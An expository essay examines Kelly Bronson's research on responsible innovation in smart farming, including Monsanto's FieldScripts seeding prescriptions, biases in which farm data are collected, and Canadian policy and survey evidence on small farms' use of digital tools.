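# Kelly Bronson on responsible innovation in smart farming

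## Smart farming, responsible innovation and Bronson's question

Kelly Bronson is a social scientist at the University of Ottawa who studies how new technologies affect the people who live and work with them, especially in agriculture. Much of Bronson's writing concerns smart farming, in which growers base decisions on large datasets and the software that interprets them. Bronson asks whose needs the designers of these tools consider, and who gets a say while the design can still change.

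According to the University of Ottawa's *Kelly Bronson* page, Bronson earned degrees in biology and did laboratory work in plant genetics at Queen's University before moving to the social sciences, where she earned a master's in the sociology of technology from the University of Saskatchewan and a doctorate in communication and cultural studies from York University. She directed a science and technology studies programme at St. Thomas University in New Brunswick before going to Ottawa, where she holds the Canada Research Chair in Science and Society and advises the federal government. The University of Ottawa has since announced the renewal of her chair for research on artificial intelligence and big data in the agri-food sector.

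Bronson's work on farm data grew out of earlier work on seeds. *Responsible to whom?* (2015) traced how Canadian plant breeding came to favour chemical companies and large farms. A year later, in *Food studies scholars can no longer ignore the rise of big data*, Bronson and Irena Knezevic, a communication scholar at Carleton University, reported that they could find no published critical scholarship on big data in agriculture and listed questions for such scholarship to address. They also wrote a companion piece that year, *Big Data in food and agriculture*. A 2018 paper discussed bringing rights holders, meaning people whose livelihood depends on how a technology is governed, into decisions about smart farming. *Looking through a responsible innovation lens at uneven engagements with digital farming* followed in 2019, and the book *The Immaculate Conception of Data* in 2022. The University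 of Ottawa described the book as an ethnographic account of corporate scientists, farmers who use the data and activist "hackers" who build open-source platforms. Another book, Ruder and Bronson's *AI at the Table*, is forthcoming from the University of California Press and covers the whole food chain, from automated greenhouses to grocery pricing.

### From field data to seed order

The older core of smart farming is precision agriculture, which uses sensors, positioning and software to let a farmer treat parts of a field differently. Gugganig and Bronson explain in *Perspective*, a textbook chapter on digital agriculture, that farm machinery has carried such sensors for two decades. Later, the sensor readings were combined with satellite data, and computing became powerful enough to turn the result into advice on when to plant, spray or irrigate. Some scholars reserve the term "smart farming"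 for the digitisation of the whole food system, beyond the farm.

Canadian government scientists were already recording wheat yields and weather on experimental farms in the 1920s. Bronson and Knezevic wrote that modern data collection differs in its volume and speed. They noted that speed can harm as well as help, because a skewed recommendation can now do damage on a scale that a bad ledger entry could not.

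Bronson's example in the 2018 paper was FieldScripts, a planting service from the American seed and chemical company Monsanto. Monsanto (2012) announced it as the first commercial product of a platform meant to combine plant genetics with data analysis and precision equipment. The company planned trials in 2013 and a launch in Illinois, Iowa, Indiana and Minnesota in 2014.

The process began with the farmer's own records. The farmer gave a seed dealer the field boundaries, past yields and soil fertility results, and the two of them chose which fields to enrol. PrecisionAg's *Monsanto "Connects The Dots" on IFS at Farm Progress* adds past hybrids and cropping practices to the list, and a minimum acreage as a condition of entry. Monsanto then set these records against its own data on how its hybrids perform in different environments. (A hybrid is a cross between inbred parent lines. A seed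 company sells many of them, and they do not all respond alike to poor soil or to crowding.)

Monsanto's analysis produced the name of the hybrid it ranked best for the field and a map that divided the field into zones, with a seeding rate for each. The trade calls this map a prescription. It went to an iPad in the tractor cab. Fortune's *Cropping up on every farm* (2014) describes the iPad controlling how densely the planting machine sowed seed as it moved across the field. Equipment that can do this is called variable rate technology.

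A farmer named Heepke had been sowing a flat 32,000 maize seeds on every acre. On the FieldScripts map for one 20-acre tract, the most fertile ground would get up to 40,000 seeds per acre and weaker patches might get fewer than 28,000, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *Monsanto expands precision agriculture offerings for farmers*. Monsanto, which sells the service, said that variable-rate planting could add 10 bushels per acre. To qualify for the programme, Heepke had to update equipment. Farm Progress' *Farmers test new precision field-data services* lists a new 16-row variable-rate planter, a seed-rate controller, a monitor and the iPad with its app.

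The equipment a farm has to buy matters for who can use such a tool. A per-acre fee is about the same burden for farms of any size, but a planter costs more per acre on a smaller farm. If the equipment cost $60,000 (an invented figure), it would come to $20 an acre on a 3,000-acre farm and $200 an acre on a 300-acre farm.

### What the farmer could not see, and what the farmer had to buy

Farmers could read the yield records they put into this process and the map that came out, which showed the number of seeds for each zone. But Monsanto protected the algorithm that produced the map as intellectual property, so a farmer could not find out why one hybrid had ranked above another, how heavily the model weighed soil tests against past harvests, or how well the company's trial data matched the farm. Bronson called the secrecy understandable from the company's side but objected to its effect.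 She saw a similar lack of openness about how else Monsanto used the data to make money.

The farmer had one way to check the variable rate, which was to leave a few strips at the old flat rate and compare the weight of the harvests. Over several seasons, this would begin to show whether the variable rate helped. But the test only compares seeding rates. It cannot show whether a competitor's seed would have done better, because the recommendation never covered competitors' seed.

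Farm Progress reported that FieldScripts would at first work only with DEKALB, Monsanto's own seed brand, and that Monsanto would sell the service by the acre through its seed dealers. So the dealer who collected the farmer's data also sold the seed that the analysis recommended. Bronson concluded that FieldScripts tethered its users to Monsanto through a bundle of machinery, data, seeds and chemicals.

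The company's own account supports much of this. The launch material ties FieldScripts to DEKALB seed and particular planting equipment, but not to chemicals; the 2012 announcement offers a hybrid and a seeding rate. Farmers also chose which fields to enrol and could presumably plant what they liked on the rest. John Raines, who led the commercial side of the platform, pointed out that farmers were already asking their dealers which DEKALB hybrid to plant, so advice tied to a brand was not new. FieldScripts changed the form of that advice, which now came from a model that neither farmers nor their neighbours could challenge, and it sent years of field records to the seed company.

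Monsanto bought the Climate Corporation, a maker of digital farming tools, for $930 million in 2013, and by 2014 Climate was preparing to launch FieldScripts. Bayer, the German chemical and pharmaceutical group, bought Monsanto in 2018, a few months after Bronson's paper appeared; Bayer (2020) calls Monsanto a subsidiary in its payment terms for dealers. The prescriptions moved into Climate's broader platform, FieldView. In late 2015, Seed World described a "Script Creator" for seeding rates in FieldView's top tier, at $3 an acre with the first 120 acres free for new users.

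The current version is called FieldView Seed Scripts, and American Ag Network (2024) reported that premium subscribers could make as many scripts as they wanted. Farmers can base the zones on satellite images, past yields or both (Climate FieldView, *Increase productivity with variable rate prescription tools*), so they have more influence over the map than the first FieldScripts customers had. The seeding rates still come from the company's agronomic model, and each prescription is still specific to a hybrid. The *Climate Fieldview* entry in the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's observatory of farm technology lists medium and large farms, farm advisors and cooperatives as intended customers, but not small farms.

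### Responsible innovation

No one in this story need have behaved badly. Monsanto built a tool that would sell seed, and some farmers liked it. Bronson therefore needed a way to criticise a technology without finding a culprit or an accident, and took it from responsible innovation, an approach that developed in European science policy around fields such as nanotechnology and information technology. Its standard statement is *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, who asked scientists, funders and companies to take joint care of the future their work helps to make, and divided that task into four dimensions.

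Anticipation means working out in advance what an innovation might lead to, including unintended effects. Researchers can use scenarios or foresight exercises, which they need to repeat as a project goes on, and they need to consider bad outcomes as well as good ones. For a seeding tool, they might ask what would happen to independent seed dealers, and to varieties on which nobody has gathered data, if most maize growers in a county followed prescriptions from one seed company.

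Reflexivity means that researchers question their own motives and the assumptions they no longer recognize as assumptions. For example, a team might ask why it judged a prescription by bushels per acre rather than by profit after seed costs or the stability of harvests in dry years. Codes of conduct and social scientists working within technical projects are supposed to help researchers do this.

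Inclusion means involving people beyond experts and paying customers. The methods range from focus groups and citizen panels to lay seats on governing bodies. In farming, one could ask whether anyone who grows twenty kinds of vegetables on a few acres had a say in what the sensors measure.

Responsiveness is the capacity to change course in response to what developers and funders learn during a project. Suppose that growers in a trial ask to see the reasons behind each recommendation. A responsive project would have a point at which the developers would have to redesign the tool or the funder could stop paying. Some research programmes build in such points, called stage-gates. Without something similar, the other three dimensions achieve little, because a company can run a good workshop and still ship the product unchanged.

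Bronson distinguishes responsible innovation from two older practices that it resembles. Corporate social responsibility starts from a company, which looks for the concerns of its stakeholders, meaning anyone with an interest, including shareholders and suppliers, and tries to limit the harm it does. Responsible innovation as Bronson uses it starts from existing inequities and gives priority to rights holders whom earlier decisions passed over. Technology assessment adds up risks and benefits. For FieldScripts, it would weigh the extra bushels against the cost of the planter and the risk of a data leak. Bronson wants a wider discussion first about what sort of countryside people want and whether finer control of maize density is worth the effort.

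Bronson acknowledged, however, that responsible innovation has links with both technology assessment and corporate responsibility. Some technology assessment has involved more than experts weighing costs and benefits. Denmark's consensus conferences, for example, included lay citizens in the 1980s. Among forms of technology assessment, the expert-led kind differs most clearly from responsible innovation. Corporate responsibility differs more clearly still, since a company that reviews its own conduct will rarely ask whether the product should exist.

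### The argument in three steps

Bronson argues that values shape farm technology, that choices about data carry those values into the tools, and that producers whom designers have left out should therefore take part in design.

The first step draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who held that technical devices arrange power among people as well as doing their job. This claim is about effects, so good intentions do not refute it. In Bronson's seed paper, the public breeders who pursued higher yields meant to help farmers, but by her account they helped chemical companies and the largest farms instead. The paper also explains that once machinery, investment, law and habits of speech have formed around a technology, changing it becomes slow and expensive, so people have the most freedom to choose before it goes on the market.

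FieldScripts illustrates the second step. Its model worked from yields, soil fertility and field boundaries, and a model can only improve what somebody has recorded. In 2016, Bronson and Knezevic asked who decides which data to collect, and whether tools that accept only quantities could ever serve holistic farm management, which treats the farm as a single system with many variables. Most of Bronson's evidence for an answer came later, from the interviews behind the 2019 paper and from the 2022 book.

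The third step moves from how things are to what people ought to do, and the first two steps alone do not justify that move. Bronson fills the gap with an appeal to democracy. Companies, in her account, have a legal mandate to maximise profit, whereas a government that pays for research has a duty to the whole of society. This makes the argument much stronger for public programmes than for FieldScripts, which a private company paid for and any farmer was free to turn down. Someone who accepts that values enter through data, and that small producers have a right to be heard, could still doubt that hearing them would change what the engineers build.

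## How values about farming shape public research and investment

Bronson's 2018 paper starts with plant breeding, an earlier public investment whose results are already known. In the early and mid-twentieth century, the Canadian government paid for seed research at universities across the country, and farmers ran some of the experiments on their own land. The breeders wanted higher yields, including in bad growing conditions, and produced drought-tolerant and dwarf varieties of staple crops such as maize.

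They designed the seeds to work with chemical fertilisers and pesticides, so farmers who adopted them had a reason to buy the chemicals too. By Bronson's account, this strengthened the chemical companies, which went on to buy seed research facilities and eventually sold farmers several of the supplies they needed each spring. Seeking higher yields also meant spending more before the harvest, for example on certified seed. Smaller family farms could not bear that risk, and larger farms gradually absorbed them.

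Bronson blames productivist values, the view that agriculture's main aim is higher output, usually through intensive production of staple crops. The breeders meant well, but nobody had asked them to consider how continuing to put yield first would affect rural life.

That defence applies to the breeders but not the government. Bronson notes that in 1969 a federal task force made it a policy goal to absorb small farms into larger ones, which it called "rationalization". This is very clear evidence for her argument that values guide public decisions. But it makes the seeds' effect on farm size harder to prove, because a government that wanted fewer, larger farms could also use credit and subsidies, and tractors were replacing farm labour in the same decades. Yield-first research suited the concentration of farming and probably sped it up, but the history does not show how much of it the seeds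 caused.

### Signs of the same values in smart farming

Bronson then argued that the same values were guiding investment in smart farming. She drew on evidence from several sources, some of it much more directly relevant to public money than the rest.

The broadest piece of evidence was a scan of five Canadian farm papers from December 2016 to May 2017. Every article that mentioned smart tools, from drones to phone apps, showed or described only large farms that relied heavily on purchased inputs. Bronson chose farm papers because farmers and others in the food system go to them for advice and for forecasts about technology. The lack of exceptions is striking, but Bronson doesn't say how many articles there were or compare them with the papers' other coverage. If the same papers also illustrate their stories on crop prices or weather with large grain farms, the result reflects their readership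 more than anything particular to smart farming. The scan is also only indirect evidence of how Canada spends public money, because editors, not the ministers who allocate grants, choose the pictures.

"Farm Forward", a video from the tractor maker John Deere, is even further removed from public funding. It follows a farmer of the future called Terry, who sits in his living room and runs automated tractors over fields of a single crop. The video is good evidence of the customer John Deere had in mind. Bronson also cited two World Bank plans, from 2015 and 2016, which presented smart tools as a way to make irrigation and livestock farming more precise and efficient. Those are public documents, and they take input-intensive farming as their starting point. But the World Bank lends mainly to poorer countries, and its plans are not evidence of what officials in Ottawa wanted.

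In 2016 Canada's federal government gave a company about C$425,000 to develop the CX-6 Smart Seeder, a seeding machine meant to reduce emissions. Navdeep Bains, the innovation minister, said it would also "modernize" farms and create skilled jobs. Bronson objected that such a machine would be expensive to buy and would take a lot of a manager's time, so it would suit farms that can spread the cost over thousands of acres. A farmer without training in computer science would also struggle to repair it.

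In this case public money did go to a tool for large farms, but this is only one grant. *At a Digital Crossroads* (Martin, Lika and colleagues, 2026) lists five federal programmes aimed at agriculture that together spent about C$545 million in 2024–25. The seeder grant would have been less than 0.1 percent of that. To establish a pattern, someone would have to sort the grants by the size of farm that could use the result.

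The minister also talked about emissions and jobs, so his reasons were not purely productivist. The federal government gave similar reasons for its wider spending on smart farming. Bronson's stronger point is that the machine presupposes a large farm, whatever the reason for funding it. This evidence better supports the view that officials took large farms for granted than the view that they put output above everything else.

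Bronson's most useful evidence may be an interview with a data scientist who worked with Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada, the federal farm department. The scientist said that the department prepares data and leaves companies to make products from it, and that the companies "go where they're gonna make the money". This is one person's description, but it explains how public research could end up serving large farms without any official preferring them, because companies would use the government's data to make products for the customers with the most to spend.

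### The market objection

The data scientist saw nothing wrong with this arrangement, and many economists would agree. A farm with thousands of acres of canola has a large fertiliser bill and only one crop to model, so a tool that saves a few percent can pay for itself. A grower with twenty kinds of vegetables would need many models, each of which would save little. Companies that build only for the canola farm may be judging their costs correctly.

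Bronson accepts that the market may work this way, but argues that public money still carries a democratic duty. She calls the needs of small and medium-sized farms that rely on labour an area of "undone science", sociologists' term for research that nobody does because the people who would benefit have little influence over the research agenda.

The reply applies more widely in Canada than in some other countries, because public and private money are hard to separate there. Martin and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% of investment rounds in Canadian food technology still depend on public grants, a far higher share than in the United States or Britain. The figure is for food technology, not farm tools specifically. Still, a company that takes a public grant can't easily claim that its choice of customer is a purely private matter.

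Purchases by large farms are also weak evidence that a tool was worth developing. RFD News' *Precision Agriculture Returns Vary Widely Across Farm Operations* describes research by Chad Fiechter, an agricultural economist at Purdue University, on seventeen combinations of precision technologies. Only automated guidance, and yield monitors combined with grid soil sampling, made farms meaningfully more efficient. Most of the others cost more than they earned. The finding also complicates Bronson's argument, since a small farm loses little by going without an unprofitable tool.

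A democratic duty also does not settle what the government should fund. Voters might hear all sides and still prefer to support grain exports. Bronson's argument supports holding that discussion before the government spends the money, but she would need a further argument to show that it should favor small farms.

### What the environmental evidence supports

Another defence of public spending is that everyone gains when farms pollute less. If a tool keeps fertiliser out of a river, people downstream benefit whether the farm has 300 acres or 30,000, and the larger farm has more fertiliser to save. Bronson acknowledged in 2018 that reduced inputs might bring environmental gains, and the size of those gains has become clearer since.

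*Reviewing the evidence on precision agriculture and environmental sustainability*, published in *npj Sustainable Agriculture* in January 2026, covered 444 English-language academic publications. Only 54 presented evidence from field trials or models, and 45 of those showed an environmental benefit, such as lower use of fertiliser, pesticide, water or fuel, or better soil. The strongest evidence was for variable rate technology in grain farming, which reduced fertiliser use compared with spreading the same amount everywhere.

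Supporters can rightly point out that five out of six papers with evidence found a benefit, and critics that seven out of eight publications had no such evidence. The 390 publications without evidence don't show that the technology failed, but the 45 successes probably make it look somewhat better than it is, because journals are more likely to publish a trial that worked. Inside Climate News' *The Farming Industry Has Embraced 'Precision Agriculture' and AI* quotes the reviewers' complaint that some academics' claims about sustainability were "not fully tested nor supported by evidence".

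A research group led by Bronson had already studied the same question. *Sowing Sustainable Agriculture* (Orzel, 2024), a master's thesis that Bronson supervised, reports that the group reviewed 145 papers and found robust evidence, meaning field trials, in 26. Much of this evidence concerned automated sprayers and variable rate equipment, which apply chemicals where they are needed, so less drifts or leaches away. Most of the papers that seemed from their titles or abstracts to report sustainability benefits either did not measure sustainability explicitly or gave no detailed analysis. The two reviews probably cover many of the same trials, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

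Some campaigners doubt that precision agriculture brings much benefit. The HEAL Food Alliance, an American coalition concerned with health, the environment, agriculture and labour, criticised it in a September 2025 report. According to Food Tank's *New HEAL Report Calls Precision Agriculture a Distraction* (2026), the alliance pointed out that farmers were using precision technologies on about half of US maize and soybean acreage by 2010 to 2012, yet national fertiliser use had risen. The alliance would rather see federal money go to practices such as cover cropping and agroforestry, according to Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network's *New Report! Precision Agriculture distracts from real climate solutions* (2025).

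The national trend is a good reason to doubt large promises, but it can't show that the tools failed, because fertiliser use might have risen even more without them. "Precision technologies" also include automatic steering and yield monitors, which do not by themselves change how much fertiliser a farmer spreads. Precision Farming Dealer's *AEM's Benefits of Precision Ag Study Captures Policymakers' Attention* lists reductions of 8% in fertiliser and 9% in herbicide, from a study by a trade association whose members sell the machines.

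Both sides could be correct. Suppose farmers use 8% less fertiliser on each acre but plant 10% more acres (the second figure is invented). Total fertiliser use would then rise by about 1%. A field trial would count as a success even though the river might be no cleaner.

This matters for public budgets because governments increasingly pay for the tools on environmental grounds. Inside Climate News reports that two US agencies spent $200 million on precision agriculture research and development between 2017 and 2021, and that a draft Farm Bill in the House of Representatives would let precision practices qualify as conservation, with the government covering up to 90% of a farmer's costs. The trials give reasonable support to such a subsidy for variable rate fertiliser equipment on grain farms, but much less to one for sensor-based tools in general.

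The trials also leave out most of Bronson's concerns. Orzel found that academic writing on precision agriculture tends to rank economic sustainability first, environmental sustainability second and social sustainability last, and to measure sustainability by productivity and the efficient use of inputs. Orzel shares a research programme with Bronson and so is not an outside observer, but the 2026 review fits this finding. The benefits it lists concern fertiliser, pesticide, water, soil, emissions and fuel. None of these measures would show the loss of a small farm. A variable rate spreader could reduce runoff and still make it harder for a neighbouring farmer who cannot afford one to stay in business.

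### Canadian policy advice since 2025

Bronson's evidence about Canadian policy is now almost a decade old, and more recent advice to the government complicates it. *The future is digital*, published in 2025 by the Canadian Agri-Food Policy Institute, a think tank, criticized the country's main farm policy agreement for 2023 to 2028 for overlooking digital agriculture as a priority. If this is right, the federal government was doing little to promote smart farming. But government inattention also leaves companies to choose the technology's direction, which is roughly what the data scientist had described to Bronson.

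Martin and colleagues wrote the follow-up, *At a Digital Crossroads* (May 2026), for CAPI with EMILI, a non-profit that promotes the adoption of farm technology. The federal farm department paid part of the cost. They emphasise productivity and competitiveness throughout, and write of digitisation that "There is no alternative path to a resilient, high-performing sector." They recommend test sites on commercial farms, more capital for growing companies, faster and more predictable regulation, a national framework for farm data, and better coordination.

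Martin and colleagues warn that smaller farms will lose ground without deliberate action. They report that close to 80% of farms above 5,000 acres have adopted digital tools or plan to, against about 36% of farms below 2,000 acres. A farm of 1,900 acres counts as small here, so the figures are of little use for understanding the market gardens and mixed farms that concern Bronson. Martin and colleagues think good tools already exist and that cost, risk and poor connections between systems keep farmers from using them. Bronson would ask whether those tools suit small farms. If they don't, small farms may need different technology rather than help buying what already exists.

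The test sites that Martin and colleagues praise include a 5,500-acre seed farm and an 8,500-acre potato and irrigated-crop operation, both in EMILI's network in Manitoba, and a 2,000-acre site in Ontario. They argue, sensibly, that farmers want to see a tool work in a setting like their own before they buy it, but none of these three sites resembles a 50-acre farm. Martin and colleagues do call for testing across varied regions and production systems, and one of their interviewees wants farmers to set the problems that innovators work on. The report also calls for clearer rights over farm data, which goes beyond a concern with output.

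The newest advice has much the same emphasis. *AI and the future of Canadian agriculture*, published in November 2026 by the federally owned lender Farm Credit Canada, presents AI as a way to make farming more productive, resilient and competitive, and discusses why farms have been slow to adopt it. The University of Calgary's *From Fragmented Programs to a Digital Framework* includes sustainability and rural vitality as aims alongside competitiveness. It calls for data rules centred on farmers, but it too recommends more support for adoption.

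## How the choice of data leaves some farmers out

Support for adopting a tool helps only the farms that can use it. Bronson (2019) interviewed designers and engineers in North America about the technical decisions behind farm data systems, and treated those decisions as choices about values. She found that the designers and engineers held a narrow set of ideas about good farming and good technology. The data they selected favoured large farms and commodity crops. They concentrated on field crops such as maize, canola and soy, and mapped data in ways that organic growers could not use.

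In *Four reasons we should think twice about a data-driven approach*, Bronson explains the same pattern in economic terms. Companies collect most farm data on a few crops because the farms that grow them buy machinery and chemicals and can pay for advice. She accepts that this makes business sense but still calls the result biased. She compares it to software that sorts people into men and women. However well such software sorts, it is built on the assumption that there are only two groups.

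If designers' ideas about good farming determine which data they collect, designers with broader ideas would collect different data. But if customers' budgets determine it, even a designer who loves organic farming will collect data on canola. Interviews are a good way to learn what designers believe, but they can't easily separate these explanations. Both may be true, since people who spend years serving one kind of farm may well come to think of it as the normal kind.

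The bias could also continue without anyone choosing it again. Bronson notes that sensors built into precision machinery are one of the biggest sources of farm data. A farm without this machinery contributes no sensor readings, so the next version of the software will probably suit it no better than the last.

### One tool on two farms

In this invented example, a company sells software that works out how much nitrogen fertiliser to put on wheat. It trained its model on soil tests, rainfall, fertiliser rates and harvests from several thousand wheat fields, all of which received synthetic fertiliser. Customers pay $2,000 a year for a map that a variable rate spreader can follow.

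A grain farm with 1,500 acres of wheat already owns such a spreader. If the map saves $6 of fertiliser per acre, the farm saves $9,000, or $7,000 after the fee.

An organic farm of 60 acres grows five acres of wheat and uses the rest for vegetables, clover and sheep. The company has no data on the other 55 acres because nobody collected any, so the farm is left out. Even the company's wheat data are of doubtful use here, because this farm's wheat follows clover, which releases nitrogen slowly as it rots, and none of the fields in the training data were farmed that way.

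Suppose the company then collects the missing data, and the model correctly predicts how much nitrogen organic wheat needs. The output still doesn't fit the farm, because it is a map for spreading synthetic fertiliser, which organic rules forbid. The important decision on this farm was when to sow the clover and how long to leave it, and the farmer made that decision a year or more before sowing the wheat.

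The remaining obstacle is cost. Even if the company redesigned the output, a farmer with five acres of wheat who saved the same $6 per acre would save only $30 a year, and the fee is $2,000.

A grant would solve only the problem of cost. If the government paid the full fee for the original tool, the organic farmer would still have no use for the map it produced. FieldView's free first 120 acres would have covered this entire farm, but the farmer would still have needed a planter that could follow the prescription. Cost also depends partly on design, since advice sent by text message would not require a new machine.

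Bronson's 2019 finding concerns missing data and unsuitable output. These parts of her argument are more interesting than the part about equipment costs, because explaining why a small farm can't afford an expensive planter doesn't require a theory of values.

### The immaculate conception of data

In *The Immaculate Conception of Data* (2022), Bronson suggests that people who work with farm data may overlook such gaps because they believe big data are raw, free of human choices, and powerful. She calls this belief the immaculate conception of data. In a review of the book, Sullivan (2023) quotes interviewees who called data "untouched by the human" and the human "simply a shepherd" of it. Their daily work contradicted this, since scientists and farmers have to check soil algorithms against conditions on the ground and feed crop information into the models.

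The belief that data are simply facts about fields is useful to a company that sells farm advice. It makes a recommendation based on data look more like a discovery than a sales pitch, and it implies that collecting more data should make farming more efficient and greener. Bronson does not think the people who talk this way are dupes. As Sullivan explains, they actively use the idea to justify their work, and it also hides the politics of the data.

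Bronson found that activists who oppose corporate control of farm data share the companies' faith in what data can do. The activists came from groups such as farmOS, an open-source farm management platform; Farm Hack, a network for sharing tool designs; and the Gathering for Open Agricultural Technology. They want a future driven by farmers and see open data and software as a way to get there.

The wheat example shows why open access would not be enough. If the company published all its data, the organic grower could download thousands of records of wheat grown with synthetic fertiliser but would still have nothing on clover or vegetables.

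"Raw" is an ordinary technical word, so on its own it is weak evidence that an engineer believes data are free of human choices. An engineer who calls data raw may only mean that nobody has processed them yet, and may know that somebody chose where to put the sensor. The remark about data untouched by humans is harder to explain this way.

*A Discussion of The Immaculate Conception of Data by Kelly Bronson* (Legun, Blancaneaux and colleagues, 2023) records an online book club held by sixteen scholars of food and farming in November 2022. They considered the overlap between agribusiness and activists one of the book's most important insights, but one participant objected that Bronson had described "a select group of activists". Many people in alternative food movements are much more sceptical of data.

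This objection is serious. People who volunteer to build data platforms presumably believe in data already, so finding that belief among them does not show how common it is among critics of industrial farming. The objection does not refute Bronson's narrower point that a group can fight corporate ownership of data and still neglect to ask how people produced the data.

The book club also pointed out that agribusiness and its opponents value different data, a difference that Bronson's emphasis on their shared outlook tends to obscure. A platform that records soil life and one that records fertiliser response may reflect the same faith in numbers, but an organic grower would have good reason to prefer the first. Another participant distinguished the belief that data contain no human choices from the belief that a huge volume of data will reveal what no individual could work out. For example,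 an engineer who knows every flaw in a dataset may still expect it to beat a farmer's judgement.

Sullivan's main objection is that the book largely leaves out the perspectives of farm workers and Indigenous people. Bronson does discuss how automation might turn farm workers into "machine minders" with little use for their skills. But her comparison of companies with activists leaves little room for how workers or Indigenous people themselves think about data, and they might reject the faith in data that companies and activists share. Farm workers clearly count as rights holders in Bronson's sense, so the omission matters by her own standard.

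The book focuses mostly on North America. Participants in the book club contrasted the view of data as something to extract with a Māori view, in which people who take data from their land or plants have duties as guardians. Strömberg (2023), in *"Flawless" data*, also wanted to hear more from Indigenous communities and from smallholders in the Global South. These points don't refute what Bronson found among North American companies, but farmers elsewhere may not see the same problem or want open data as the solution.

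### Who uses digital tools

Large farms in Canada use more digital technology than smaller ones. Toronto Metropolitan University (2025) reported that 81% of operations above 5,000 acres used digital tools, close to the figure Martin and colleagues gave for farms that had adopted such tools or planned to. Future Skills Centre (2025) also described many small businesses as left out, but its definition of farm technology includes greenhouses and vertical farms, which have little to do with prescriptions for maize.

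Much of the research on the use of digital farming tools leaves out the same farmers as the tools themselves. USDA Economic Research Service (2023) traced the use of digital technology in American row crops between 1996 and 2019 and found that it had generally grown, with wide differences between technologies and crops. Figures for row crops don't show what market gardeners use.

Bronson and Patricia Larkin, a health-risk scientist at the University of Ottawa, conducted a survey as part of Diversity by Design, a three-year project that began in 2021. According to the university, one of the project's goals was to examine whether public investment in digital agriculture serves biodiverse farms.

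In *The use of digital agriculture by Ontario's small farmers*, Bronson and Larkin report a survey of about 115 producers in eastern Ontario and western Quebec, along with 12 farm visits. Their presentation, *The uses of digital agriculture by producers*, gives the number of respondents as 109. They counted farms under 10 acres as small and farms over 100 acres as large. A 150-acre farm is large in this survey but falls in the smallest group that Martin and colleagues reported, so combining the two sets of figures would be a mistake.

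Few respondents were hostile to technology. When Bronson and Larkin asked them to define digital agriculture, 48% did so in positive terms and about 12% in negative ones. Respondents most often named marketing as its main advantage. Small and alternative farms relied on familiar communication tools to find customers and keep in touch with them, so they were using digital technology, though not the precision equipment usually associated with it.

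Among small farms, 18% raised price as a barrier, compared with 9% of large farms. If the three size groups were about equal, this would be six or seven small farms and three large ones, so a few different answers could remove the gap. In Diversity by Design's *Summary of Questions and Answers During Outreach with Members of Agricultural Associations*, the project team acknowledged that the sample was too small to reveal reliable patterns of adoption, so the survey is more useful for what farmers said they wanted than for its percentages.

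The latest official warning concerns AI. *AI risks widening the gap between big and small farms* (McIntyre, 2026), published in The Logic on 7 December, describes a briefing note from Environment and Climate Change Canada, the federal environment department. Officials estimated that AI in precision tools could cut herbicide use by up to 90% and farm energy use by up to 25%. Farms that can afford the tools could gain a considerable commercial advantage, and officials also cautioned that farmers might lose skills they now learn by doing the work themselves.

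Sarah Rotz, who studies digital agriculture at York University in Toronto, told McIntyre that dependence on AI could speed up the concentration of farmland. She said the existing technological divide had already made it easier for large farms to get loans and buy more land. If she is right, unequal use of technology is both a cause and a result of unequal farm size, but McIntyre gives no measurement of the effect.

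For AI, the gap is still mostly a forecast. McIntyre cites Statistics Canada figures from the second quarter of 2026, in which only 4.5% of businesses in farming, forestry, fishing and hunting reported using AI in their production or services over the past year. The figure doesn't separate farms from the other businesses or compare large farms with small ones. It may also miss farmers who don't think of a camera-guided sprayer as AI. Still, if use is anywhere near this low, AI has probably had little effect on the size of Canadian farms so far.

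### Whether design is the reason

Large farms might use more digital tools than small ones even if designers had thought carefully about every kind of grower, because they have more money, more land over which to spread the cost, and more staff to learn the software. To show that design matters separately from these advantages, a study could give small farms the existing tools for free, with training, and see whether they used them, but none of these studies did so.

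The Ontario and Quebec farm visits come closest to showing that design has an effect apart from price. Diversity by Design reports that market gardeners generally did not adopt commercial precision tools. The reasons included cost and the lack of a return on a small farm, but also tractors unsuited to the land and software that did not really cover the crops. These reasons match all three obstacles in the wheat example. The visits support Bronson's view that price is only part of the problem, but twelve farms are too few to show how much of the problem is due to price.

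Farmers' requests are stronger evidence of an unmet need than their not owning a particular machine. Some farmers asked for things that a seeding map for maize wouldn't provide. Several wanted software to store records for organic certification, although others doubted that it could handle so many crops and animals. One wanted affordable small machinery that could identify and target weeds. Another, who was happy to have no internet or phone reception on the farm, asked for a tool that would measure soil carbon without a connection.

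One respondent, however, praised a commercial system that waters a greenhouse and controls its temperature, and said the greenhouse held the farm's most valuable crops. Companies do make automation for horticulture when the crop is valuable enough, which fits the market explanation at least as well as one based on designers' values.

The difference between Quebec and Ontario also complicates the argument. The team found noticeably more digital technology on Quebec farms and attributed this to provincial support that was better, or at least easier for farmers to find and use. If similar farms have access to the same products but use them at different rates, public policy must explain some of the difference. But the team said the gap was not necessarily in precision equipment. Quebec's support may have helped farmers buy tools that already suited them, without making machinery designed for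 large farms any more suitable.

In *HCI for Agroecology*, Prost, Crivellaro and colleagues (2026) studied human-computer interaction (HCI) on small-scale agroecological farms in Northern England. Agroecological farmers try to work with natural processes and usually grow a variety of crops. The researchers interviewed 21 people on 11 farms, for two and a half hours on average. The farms ranged from a two-acre market garden to 1,000 acres of grassland. They estimate that the region has only 15 to 20 such farms, so they reached more than half of them.

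None of the farms used sensing or automation, but all the farmers used some digital tools. Spreadsheets were ubiquitous, and some farmers used them to plan more than 50 crop varieties in a season. The farmers did without subscription apps and farm robots mainly because of cost, not ideology. Prost and colleagues concluded that these farmers were far from opposed to technology but lacked suitable tools. They recommend that designers make tools that work with diverse crops, survive rain and mud, and don't require ongoing subscription fees.

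Some of the growers interviewed did not use the tools because they preferred to rely on their own senses. One thought that looking at the land revealed more than a soil test, and another liked watering by hand because it was a chance to see how the plants were doing. Two had worked in IT and took up growing partly to get away from computers. A better, cheaper sensor might not interest these growers, and a farmer who considers a tool and turns it down has not been excluded by its design.

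Some of the study's findings would make the activists in Bronson's book uncomfortable. Some participants described open-source or home-made alternatives to commercial software as "clunky" or "unworkable", and farms often used Google's free programs instead. One grower who admired open-source work said nobody on the team was technical enough to take it on. Although open code was available, these farms still lacked a tool that suited their work and the time to learn it.

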